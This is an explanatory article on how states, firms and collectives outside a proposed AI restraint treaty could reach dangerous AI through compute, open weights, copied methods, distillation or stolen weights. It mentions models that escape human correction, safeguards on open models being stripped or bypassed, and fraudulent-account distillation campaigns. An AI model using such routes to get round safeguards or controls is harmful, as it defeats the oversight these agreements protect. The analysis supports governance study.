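# Non-signatory states, rogue firms and open collectives outside an AI restraint agreement

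## What a restraint agreement forbids and who can be outside it

An AI restraint agreement is an international agreement that limits how far or how fast its members advance frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. As of December 2026 there are detailed proposals but no binding agreement. Any such treaty would bind only the states that join it, but a dangerous AI system could come from anyone with enough computers, money and skill, including people whose government never signed. How serious this problem is depends on who stays out, what they own and how fast they could use it.

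Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training uses specialized chips, whose computing power is usually expressed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations a second. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further, so once a developer publishes them ("open weights"), nobody can recall them.

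### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would found the agreement and govern it by consensus, and other states would join. It aims to keep everyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Every restraint agreement needs such a danger line, a level of capability that nobody is meant to reach. But nobody can tell before training how close a new model will come to that line, so the articles limit things that inspectors can count.

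| Activity | Rule for members and everyone under their law |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report of code, data and compute; approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of older models with more than 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, and a move to a monitored facility |
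| Research into stronger or cheaper training, or better AI chips | Monitoring or ban |
| Selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members | Refusal by default |

The training ban's threshold is below the level the industry had already reached in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24, many of them with open weights. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, adds that about 30 had passed 10^25. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already published, and their draft only limits how much further training those models get.

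The limit on clusters works together with the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and on fairly optimistic assumptions they need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone who hides a cluster just under the limit therefore gains little unless training methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year, so the agreement restricts research too, a provision they call controversial. The research restrictions also cover decentralized training, in which many separate computers train one model over the ordinary internet. Members may not fund, teach or publish prohibited work.

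These thresholds rest partly on a judgment from August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training and leave the everyday running of models mostly alone. That may no longer be true, and anyone applying the thresholds now has to check it first. If models can do such research, inspectors also have to find out what people are running on every large cluster, which is much harder.

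Under the draft, members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members by default and would sell them other advanced chips only with authorization. Non-members could still rent computing power inside member states, under monitoring. The export rules are backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities, whether or not the state involved has signed.

Scher and colleagues justify this reach with two estimates. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". Both estimates date from 2025 and describe catching up with the frontier at that time. The step that matters for an outsider is the one from that frontier to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say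 it is unclear how long that would take.

### Plan A

The main alternative slows progress without stopping it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which this group of forecasters published in July 2026 under the subtitle "Plan A", is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors offer it as a recommendation and not as a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, gives an unofficial outline in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5% of the existing ones, and put them in data centres that each side can audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability in step, and pause in the mid-2030s at models around the level of the best human minds. (The AI Futures Project also treats a much longer stop, its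 "Plan S", as a serious option.)

Other countries join Plan A late, as observers with little say, in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander regards including them as a courtesy the plan could do without, because he thinks they could not get far with AI on their own. MIRI builds a good part of its treaty on the worry that they could. If Alexander is right, most of the trouble with outsiders goes away, but his claim has to remain true for as long as the restraint lasts. He expects chips and algorithms to keep improving, and thinks academic-grade hardware may one day be enough to train a dangerous model.

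### Four kinds of outsider

An outsider is any state, firm, group or person that the agreement does not bind in practice. These kinds of outsider differ most in who could make them stop.

A holdout state declines to join the agreement or withdraws from it. It has territory, power stations and a treasury, and it can protect a project with its own laws and army. It does not need to hide anything. Only other states can stop it, through trade, pressure or force.

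Firms in permissive jurisdictions are a different problem, because their host government may have no ambitions in AI. A permissive jurisdiction is a state whose law or lax enforcement lets firms do what signatories forbid. Its government may want the investment, or it may not monitor what firms do. The firm brings capital and experienced staff, but it also depends on suppliers, banks and customers, many of them in signatory states, which gives the signatories leverage over it.

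Open collectives build AI in public, with pooled labour or computers and no single owner. Most members may well live in signatory states, where the law applies to each of them, but the collective is still outside the agreement in practice. A court has nobody to serve with an order that would shut down the whole project, and if a few members drop out, the others carry on.

The remaining outsiders are wealthy individuals and fringe groups. A billionaire can buy chips and hire people without needing revenue or anyone's approval. A sect or militant group usually can't, but it may want an outcome that everyone else is trying to avoid. Ordinary police could stop either if they knew about the project.

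A signatory that promises restraint and admits inspectors while running a hidden project belongs in none of these groups. Scher and colleagues likewise list covert state-backed projects inside the agreement separately from countries outside it. Inspectors can compare a cheating signatory's declared inventories with sales records, and MIRI's draft would let them carry out up to 20 short-notice inspections a year on each member's territory. They have little beyond ordinary intelligence work to use against an outsider. However, the cheating signatory probably starts with more chips and better staff than an outsider does.

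Plan A allows for 1.5% of chips staying hidden and, according to Astral Codex Ten, calculates that a government would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. The 1.5% is an allowance for Chinese or American cheating, so it should not be read as an estimate of what a third country or a volunteer network could do.

### Cases that strain the sorting

A signatory is cheating if its government runs or protects a forbidden project. If the government merely lacks the inspectors or the will to enforce the rules, the state is in practice a permissive jurisdiction, and its firms count as outsiders. These firms could be more dangerous than firms in a holdout state. Under MIRI's draft, chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, so a lax member can import chips that a holdout cannot. The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment. The United States and China must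 both agree to each transfer, after judging the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

A firm with offices in both signatory and non-signatory states has to be treated as two parts, one inside the agreement and one outside. A signatory home government can forbid the parent company to fund or assist prohibited work abroad. The outside part consists of what would still be available for that work after such an order, such as chips already in the non-signatory state, copies of model weights, and staff who are willing to move. Chips that the foreign office rents inside a signatory state don't count as outside, because inspectors can monitor them and their owner can cut off access.

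The draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The state would then have little capacity to build AI and would face the same measures as any other non-member. But a state that leaves in order to build AI has the least reason to comply. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its programme under United Nations sanctions. Scher and colleagues cite this case as evidence against their own proposal. It is safer to assume that a withdrawing state will keep the chips it holds when it gives notice.

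Taiwan is the reverse case. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the inspection agency. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, which would bring Taiwan under the agreement without its signing. This matters a great deal because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

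### The pacts of December 2026

The existing pacts require little compared with either proposal. Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have signed an accord with the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Even with legal force, the accord would govern how companies check their models but would not limit how capable those models become.

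China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China describes its aims as international cooperation and global governance. The United States also has Pax Silica, a declaration that the State Department launched with partner countries in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. Neither pact caps frontier development, but they give a rough idea of which governments already work with which superpower.

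The United States and China have agreed on very little. On 26 September 2026 they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Three days later President Trump said he did not want to work with President Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* (KSL) reports his remarks and a poll in which 55% of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good.

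MIRI's draft and Plan A both begin with a deal between the United States and China. The two countries have not signed one, so strictly speaking there are no outsiders yet. Any estimate of who would be outside has to assume that both have signed.

### What an assessor has to find out

Six questions apply to each outsider. They are in this order because the second rules out many candidates, and the remaining questions need no answer for them.

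1. What is needed? How many chips, months, dollars and skilled people would it take to reach the danger line?
2. Who has these things, or could get them despite the export rules?
3. How soon could they finish, given that the requirements fall as methods improve?
4. Would anyone see the project while it was still under way?
5. Could anyone stop it in the time left, and would they be willing to?
6. Does restraint still pay? The first five answers, taken over all outsiders, give the outsider hazard: the yearly chance that some outsider crosses the danger line, given that none has yet. Signatories have to set that hazard against the danger of resuming the race themselves. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders facing a choice of this kind, between the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement and the risk of tearing up the agreement and building it first.

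## Turning a forbidden capability into chips, time, money and people

Governments may want to forbid a capability, but inspectors and intelligence agencies can only look for chips, buildings, payments and people. To connect the two, an assessor decides what level of capability is dangerous, estimates how much compute it would take to train a model to that level, and works out how long a given outsider would take to supply that compute. The last step is simple arithmetic, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first two.

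### Three danger lines

Discussions of outsiders often run three danger lines together: matching today's best models, enabling mass-casualty misuse, and automating AI research or escaping human control.

A developer reaches parity when its model matches the best ones now on sale. Claims that one country or company is so many months behind another are usually about parity, because benchmarks can measure it. The best public figure for the computing needed comes from Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026),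 a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter on the post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more. So 10^26 FLOP is a fair round figure for parity in December 2026, though perhaps too low for the very best models.

A model crosses the misuse line when it would let people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers test for this by experiment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one design in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without the model, and testers compare their success rates. Such a test doesn't measure how much compute a model needs to cross the line. The line could be well below parity, since a model may need to be good at biology more than it needs general ability. A leading company can sell a model that has crossed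 the line if its safeguards keep customers from using the dangerous capability, but an outsider may not add safeguards.

MIRI's draft and Plan A are mostly about the loss-of-control line. A model crosses it when it can automate AI research, so that each generation builds a stronger one with little human help, or when people can no longer stop or correct it. Nobody knows how much compute this takes, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge when they set their thresholds. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), lists the compute needed for key capabilities among the open technical questions that matter most to governments. They write that only the United States and perhaps China could meet the requirement if it is far above anything used so far, but that small groups could if it is very low.

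At today's efficiency, the loss-of-control line could therefore be anywhere from just above 10^26 FLOP to beyond 10^29. Pruet and colleagues mention an economic model from the research group Epoch AI in which human-level AI takes 2,500 times the compute of the largest training run to date. That multiple is a scenario assumption nobody has measured, but it gives some idea of the upper end. The largest runs of 2025 used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, which would put the line above 10^29. The lower end may be uncomfortably close to the size of those runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the productivity gains from automated research are still too small to set off runaway progress, but that gains from newer systems are likely approaching the necessary level.

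An assessor who uses the wrong threshold will misjudge the outsider. For example, a mid-sized state could reach parity and still be a factor of a thousand short of automating research, while a militant group with no hope of parity might cross the misuse threshold.

### From chips to training time

Training compute is a product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

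Speed is the chip's rated maximum, about 10^15 operations a second for one H100-equivalent. Utilisation is the share of that maximum used for useful work. It is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes 30% for the largest data centres, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate training costs. The examples here use 35%.

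Sixteen H100-equivalents, MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster, perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 5.6 × 10^15 useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 1.8 × 10^8 seconds, or 5.7 years. MIRI estimates two years for the same run because it assumes a higher speed per chip. Finishing in two years requires nearly 10^15 useful operations per chip per second, which an H100 can reach by calculating with less precise numbers at about 50% utilisation. A cautious assessor should use the two-year figure.

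Ten thousand H100-equivalents reach 10^26 FLOP in about 11 months. The table gives the time for other combinations, still at 35%.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.7 years | 570 years | 57,000 years |
| 1,000 | 33 days | 9 years | 900 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 11 months | 90 years |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 33 days | 9 years |

The uncertainty about where the loss-of-control line falls outweighs everything else in the table. An outsider with 10,000 chips could reach the line in a year if it is near 10^26, but could not reach it at 10^28 without better methods or many more chips.

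Buying 10,000 H100s at 2025 prices costs a little over $300 million. An outsider who rents needs about 79 million chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP, so each dollar in the hourly price per chip adds about $79 million. Older models were cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which used less than 10^26 FLOP, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to an Anthropic statement reproduced in Willison (2025).

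These quantities are small next to the world's supply. In December 2025 Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide and put the largest single sites at about 300,000, so 10,000 chips would be less than 0.1% of the total. Plan A's 1.5% allowance for hidden chips would be roughly 235,000 chips on that count. Gathered in one place, those chips could complete a 10^26 run in two weeks. This is consistent with the plan's calculation that cheating would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage over rivals who are also improving, because parity with a 2026 model is a much lower bar. But anyone who thinks parity is dangerous should find the 1.5% allowance alarming.

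### How fast the requirement falls

The compute needed for a fixed capability falls as developers find better methods and data. If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor g each year, a capability that takes R operations today will take R / g^y after y years. If g is 6, a run of 10^26 FLOP shrinks to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, and 10,000 chips finish it in 8 weeks instead of 11 months.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as C = k ln F + b, where k measures how strongly capability rises with compute and b represents the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 on average by comparing models of different sizes that share the same recipe,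 using three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise in capability from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Estimates vary widely around that average. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly gain, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues put the full range at a factor of 1 to 50 per year. At a factor of 1, an outsider's position never improves, while at 50 a small cluster could catch up with today's frontier in a couple of years.

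Followers may also make faster algorithmic progress than leaders. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a far higher rate among developers reproducing a capability that someone else already has. One critic replied that the result relies on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Such a model is easy to match later with less compute, but a model from the most efficient developers would not be. The objection seems right, so the rate depends on whose model the outsider is trying to match.

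It would be unwise to treat six as a ceiling, because there are signs that progress sped up in 2026, after Ho and colleagues' data ends. OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code before any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this measure has improved about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute and better data could each explain part of that. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, broader measures of capability show no comparable jump, and researchers don't agree on why.

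The formula also gives the time an outsider with a fixed cluster must wait until a run fits into twelve months.

| Cluster and target | Wait at 1.5× a year | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips, 10^26 FLOP today | 16 years | 5.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 1,000 chips, 10^26 FLOP today | 5.4 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 chips, 10^28 FLOP today | 11 years | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |

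Here the yearly gain matters more than the number of chips. Sixteen chips with a sixfold yearly gain reach the capability sooner than a thousand chips with a 1.5-fold gain. An outsider who can also buy the latest chips has a further advantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times, which, combined with the sixfold gain, would cut the cost of a fixed capability nearly eightfold a year.

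This is why Kaplan's disclosure worried some supporters of restraint. As backslashN points out, Plan A assumes researchers can safely publish better methods because every cluster large enough to exploit them is monitored. If leading models need less than 10^26 FLOP, that assumption fails earlier than planned. Even under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, developers could train models as good as today's after 2.6 years of sixfold annual gains, or 4.2 years of threefold annual gains, unless the signatories lowered the ceiling or suppressed the research behind the gains.

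### Whether efficiency gains depend on large experiments

All these estimates of yearly gains come from a period when leading developers kept buying more chips. A restraint agreement would end that, at least for signatories. If the gains came from the growing scale of the work, they would slow under restraint, and outsiders would benefit less from waiting.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that much of the gain in training efficiency depends on scale. They tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that language-model training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others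 from the literature brought the total to under a hundredfold.

They found most of the missing gain when they trained models at a range of sizes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, beat the older LSTM design by a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one. They extrapolated to an advantage of about 350 at around 10^22 FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data account for 88% of the progress they could explain (measured on a logarithmic scale). Someone with only 10^16 FLOP would have seen perhaps a twentyfold gain over a decade, less than the gain from better hardware.

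Gundlach and colleagues argue that an outsider short of compute gets less out of each improvement, and may never discover the important ones, because an idea that helps only at large scale looks mediocre in a small test. But the largest transformer in their own experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 350 rests on a long extrapolation. The study also ends in 2023, before most of the progress in reinforcement learning.

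Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that gains from new methods depend on scale but thinks this would hardly slow a leading company whose compute stopped growing. In his invented example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3. If the company had applied the new methods to its smaller 2025 budget of 10^25, it might have measured a gain of 2.5. The difference is small because compute only tripled, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compare methods across a decade in which compute grew enormously.

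Both arguments can be right because they apply to different actors. A state that already owns a large cluster when restraint begins could keep improving at roughly the recent rate, but a group with sixteen chips probably could not. That would make the top row of the table above too pessimistic.

It is also unclear how large an experiment must be to yield useful findings about frontier models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated how far research labour can replace research compute. Their baseline model makes the two strong substitutes, so more or better researchers, including AI ones, could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second model, where useful experiments must grow along with frontier training runs, the estimated substitutability falls to about zero, and extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Both estimates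 rest on thin data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also describes the evidence as mixed.

If experiments must be large, a cap on big clusters slows discovery everywhere, which also slows outsiders who rely on published methods. If small experiments are enough, progress can continue in ordinary laboratories until someone restricts the research itself, as MIRI's draft would. Until there is better evidence, an assessor should run every estimate at least twice, once with gains of around 1.5 a year and once with six or more, and should not average the results, because they apply to different situations.

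### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one successful training run. Before that run, a developer does many smaller ones to find a recipe that works, and discards most of them. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A 10^26 run at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $240 million, well under 1% of the current yearly rate. Much of the remainder pays for serving customers, so it is not all research spending. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute for research to improve capabilities and 19% for serving customers.

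An estimate that leaves out experiments greatly understates the time and money a newcomer would need. The error is smaller for a newcomer that can follow a published recipe or start from open weights, and largest for one that has to go beyond anything published, as crossing the loss-of-control line would probably require.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple equation in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. By this equation, an outsider with as much research labour as a leading company but a hundredth of its research compute would progress about eight times more slowly. It would need around 43 times the company's labour to match its pace. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is more accurate, no amount of labour would be enough.

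AI can now supply some of that labour. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year. According to Tadepalli, it attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. He thinks the share is below half after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic would have bought for its more productive researchers. The disagreement matters for outsiders because the more AI did by itself, the more they could gain just by getting hold of a good model.

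Data and training environments are also missing. In reinforcement learning, an environment is a set of tasks whose answers can be marked automatically, such as programming problems with tests. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan's figures show that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same result from the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its reasoning model o3 in the first stage but scored 137 on the index against o3's 149. An outsider with chips and a large collection of text but few good environments will end up with a weaker model than its compute suggests. An assessor who watches only the first stage of training can also underestimate a group, because good environments could greatly improve an unremarkable model.

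The formula assumes 35% utilisation, but engineers have to work to achieve that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that companies do a lot of work just to keep utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters grow, and that outsiders overlook this work because the percentage barely changes. At 15% utilisation, which is plausible for an inexperienced team whose runs keep crashing, 10,000 chips would need more than two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, instead of 11 months. Counting chips therefore overstates what rich newcomers can do, and the movements of a few dozen experienced engineers may be a better warning than another shipment of hardware.

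Finally, a training-only estimate omits the compute needed to run the model. This matters little for misuse, since one copy on a few chips may be enough, but it matters a lot for automated research, which requires many copies working at once and more chips for the experiments they design. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of all research compute at Anthropic during one week in July 2026. A training-only estimate therefore overstates the danger from an outsider who can barely manage the final training run.

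It can also understate the danger. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving at a task as they spend more compute on it, well past the most they ever used per task in training. The same weights might then be harmless on a small compute budget but reach a forbidden capability on a large one. An outsider who owns the training cluster can use all of it to run the model as soon as training ends. One who rented the cluster has to keep renting it, which gives the owner of the chips more time to notice.

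## What outsiders can copy: open weights, published methods and distillation

The training times worked out so far are for an outsider who starts with only chips and data. No real outsider has to start there, because anyone can download a strong model for free, read how other developers trained theirs, and pay for access to a stronger closed model and train on its answers. Some outsiders may also be able to steal weights.

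### Downloading open weights

An outsider who downloads an open model doesn't have to train it and only needs hardware to run it. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.1 terabytes when stored at one byte each. Sixteen H100s, MIRI's limit for unmonitored hardware, have almost 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, so they could run Ergo with little room to spare.

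The outsider can also train the model further. According to a second-hand account in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, many Chinese companies keep up by starting from a strong base model that DeepSeek publishes and doing only the later stages of training themselves. Further training can also remove safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Attackers may not even need to retrain the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

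Open models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders are further behind those companies than these figures show.

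Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The choice of benchmarks may explain some of the spread. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers cannot train towards. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. Three months probably understates the lag in general usefulness, but it is the right figure for a worst case.

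AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure based on GLM-5.3, although some of the scores behind it come from only a few tests. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. AISI's report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), concludes that open models have become more capable but the gap has broadly held.

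### Copying published methods

An outsider who copies a published method avoids many of the experiments that come before a final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. Followers who know that an approach works can better decide where to put their effort. Methods also spread through gossip and job changes, which a ban on publication would not stop.

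Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. The follower still has to find out which details matter and then do its own training run, which might take three months, while the leaders keep advancing. Leaders can also copy followers. These are good reasons to think a follower won't win a race, but they matter less under a restraint agreement, because the leaders would have stopped and the outsider would only have to reach a fixed danger threshold. A shortage of new methods to copy would hold the outsider back. MIRI's draft is meant to create that shortage, whereas Plan A would share algorithms and keep weights closed.

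### Distilling a closed model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An outsider sends a large set of prompts to the stronger model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to predict them. It usually then trains the student further with reinforcement learning.

The most valuable output is the teacher model's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with a small Llama model that initially solved under 1% of a set of school-level maths problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised that to 3%, while training on the reasoning of three commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On harder problems the reasoning helped much less, producing scores of 12% to 16%, against 11% from answers alone. The starting scores are so low that the student model was probably learning partly how to set out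 an answer. Companies can hide their models' reasoning, but in the experiment even summaries of it helped the student.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation campaigns that three Chinese companies ran through Claude's public service. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers who run large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. About 24,000 accounts produced over 16 million exchanges: 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

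Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way, but distillation can work with far fewer. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs. It scored 94% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 97% for R1, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1. About 4 billion tokens are enough for such a project. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which sixteen H100-equivalents could complete in under two days. That is well below every training limit in MIRI's draft. Because R1 is an open model, no company could have cut off access to it.

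Distillation saves less compute for broad ability than for maths. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces the compute needed for near-frontier ability several-fold, but less than tenfold. Students much smaller than their teacher lose a lot of ability, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 34% on the science questions. Students also tend to do better on benchmarks than in use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that copied behaviour degrades badly over long tasks, because the student doesn't learn how to recover from mistakes. Since automated AI research consists of long tasks, distillation probably helps less with the loss-of-control line than benchmark scores suggest.

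Distillation also depends on which models developers sell. If signatories sold only models below the danger threshold, an outsider could distill them to match their abilities but would need its own reinforcement learning and experiments to go further.

### Stealing weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights immediately gets its full capability, even if the company never released the model, and can train it further like any open model. A signatory's best stored model is therefore a possible starting point for outsiders, particularly states with capable intelligence services. Unlike publication, theft gives the model to one outsider, who may have reasons not to share it.

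### Whether followers depend on leaders

Everyone agrees that followers copy leaders, but people disagree about what would happen if the leaders stopped producing anything new to copy. Restraint by the leaders would slow everyone if followers depend on them; otherwise, the leaders would give up their lead. *America First*, a newsletter post, considers the hopeful possibility that Chinese progress tracks American progress, in which case the United States could slow the world down without a treaty. The post calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

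In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it or ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in chip export controls might together secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, so independent evidence should count for more.

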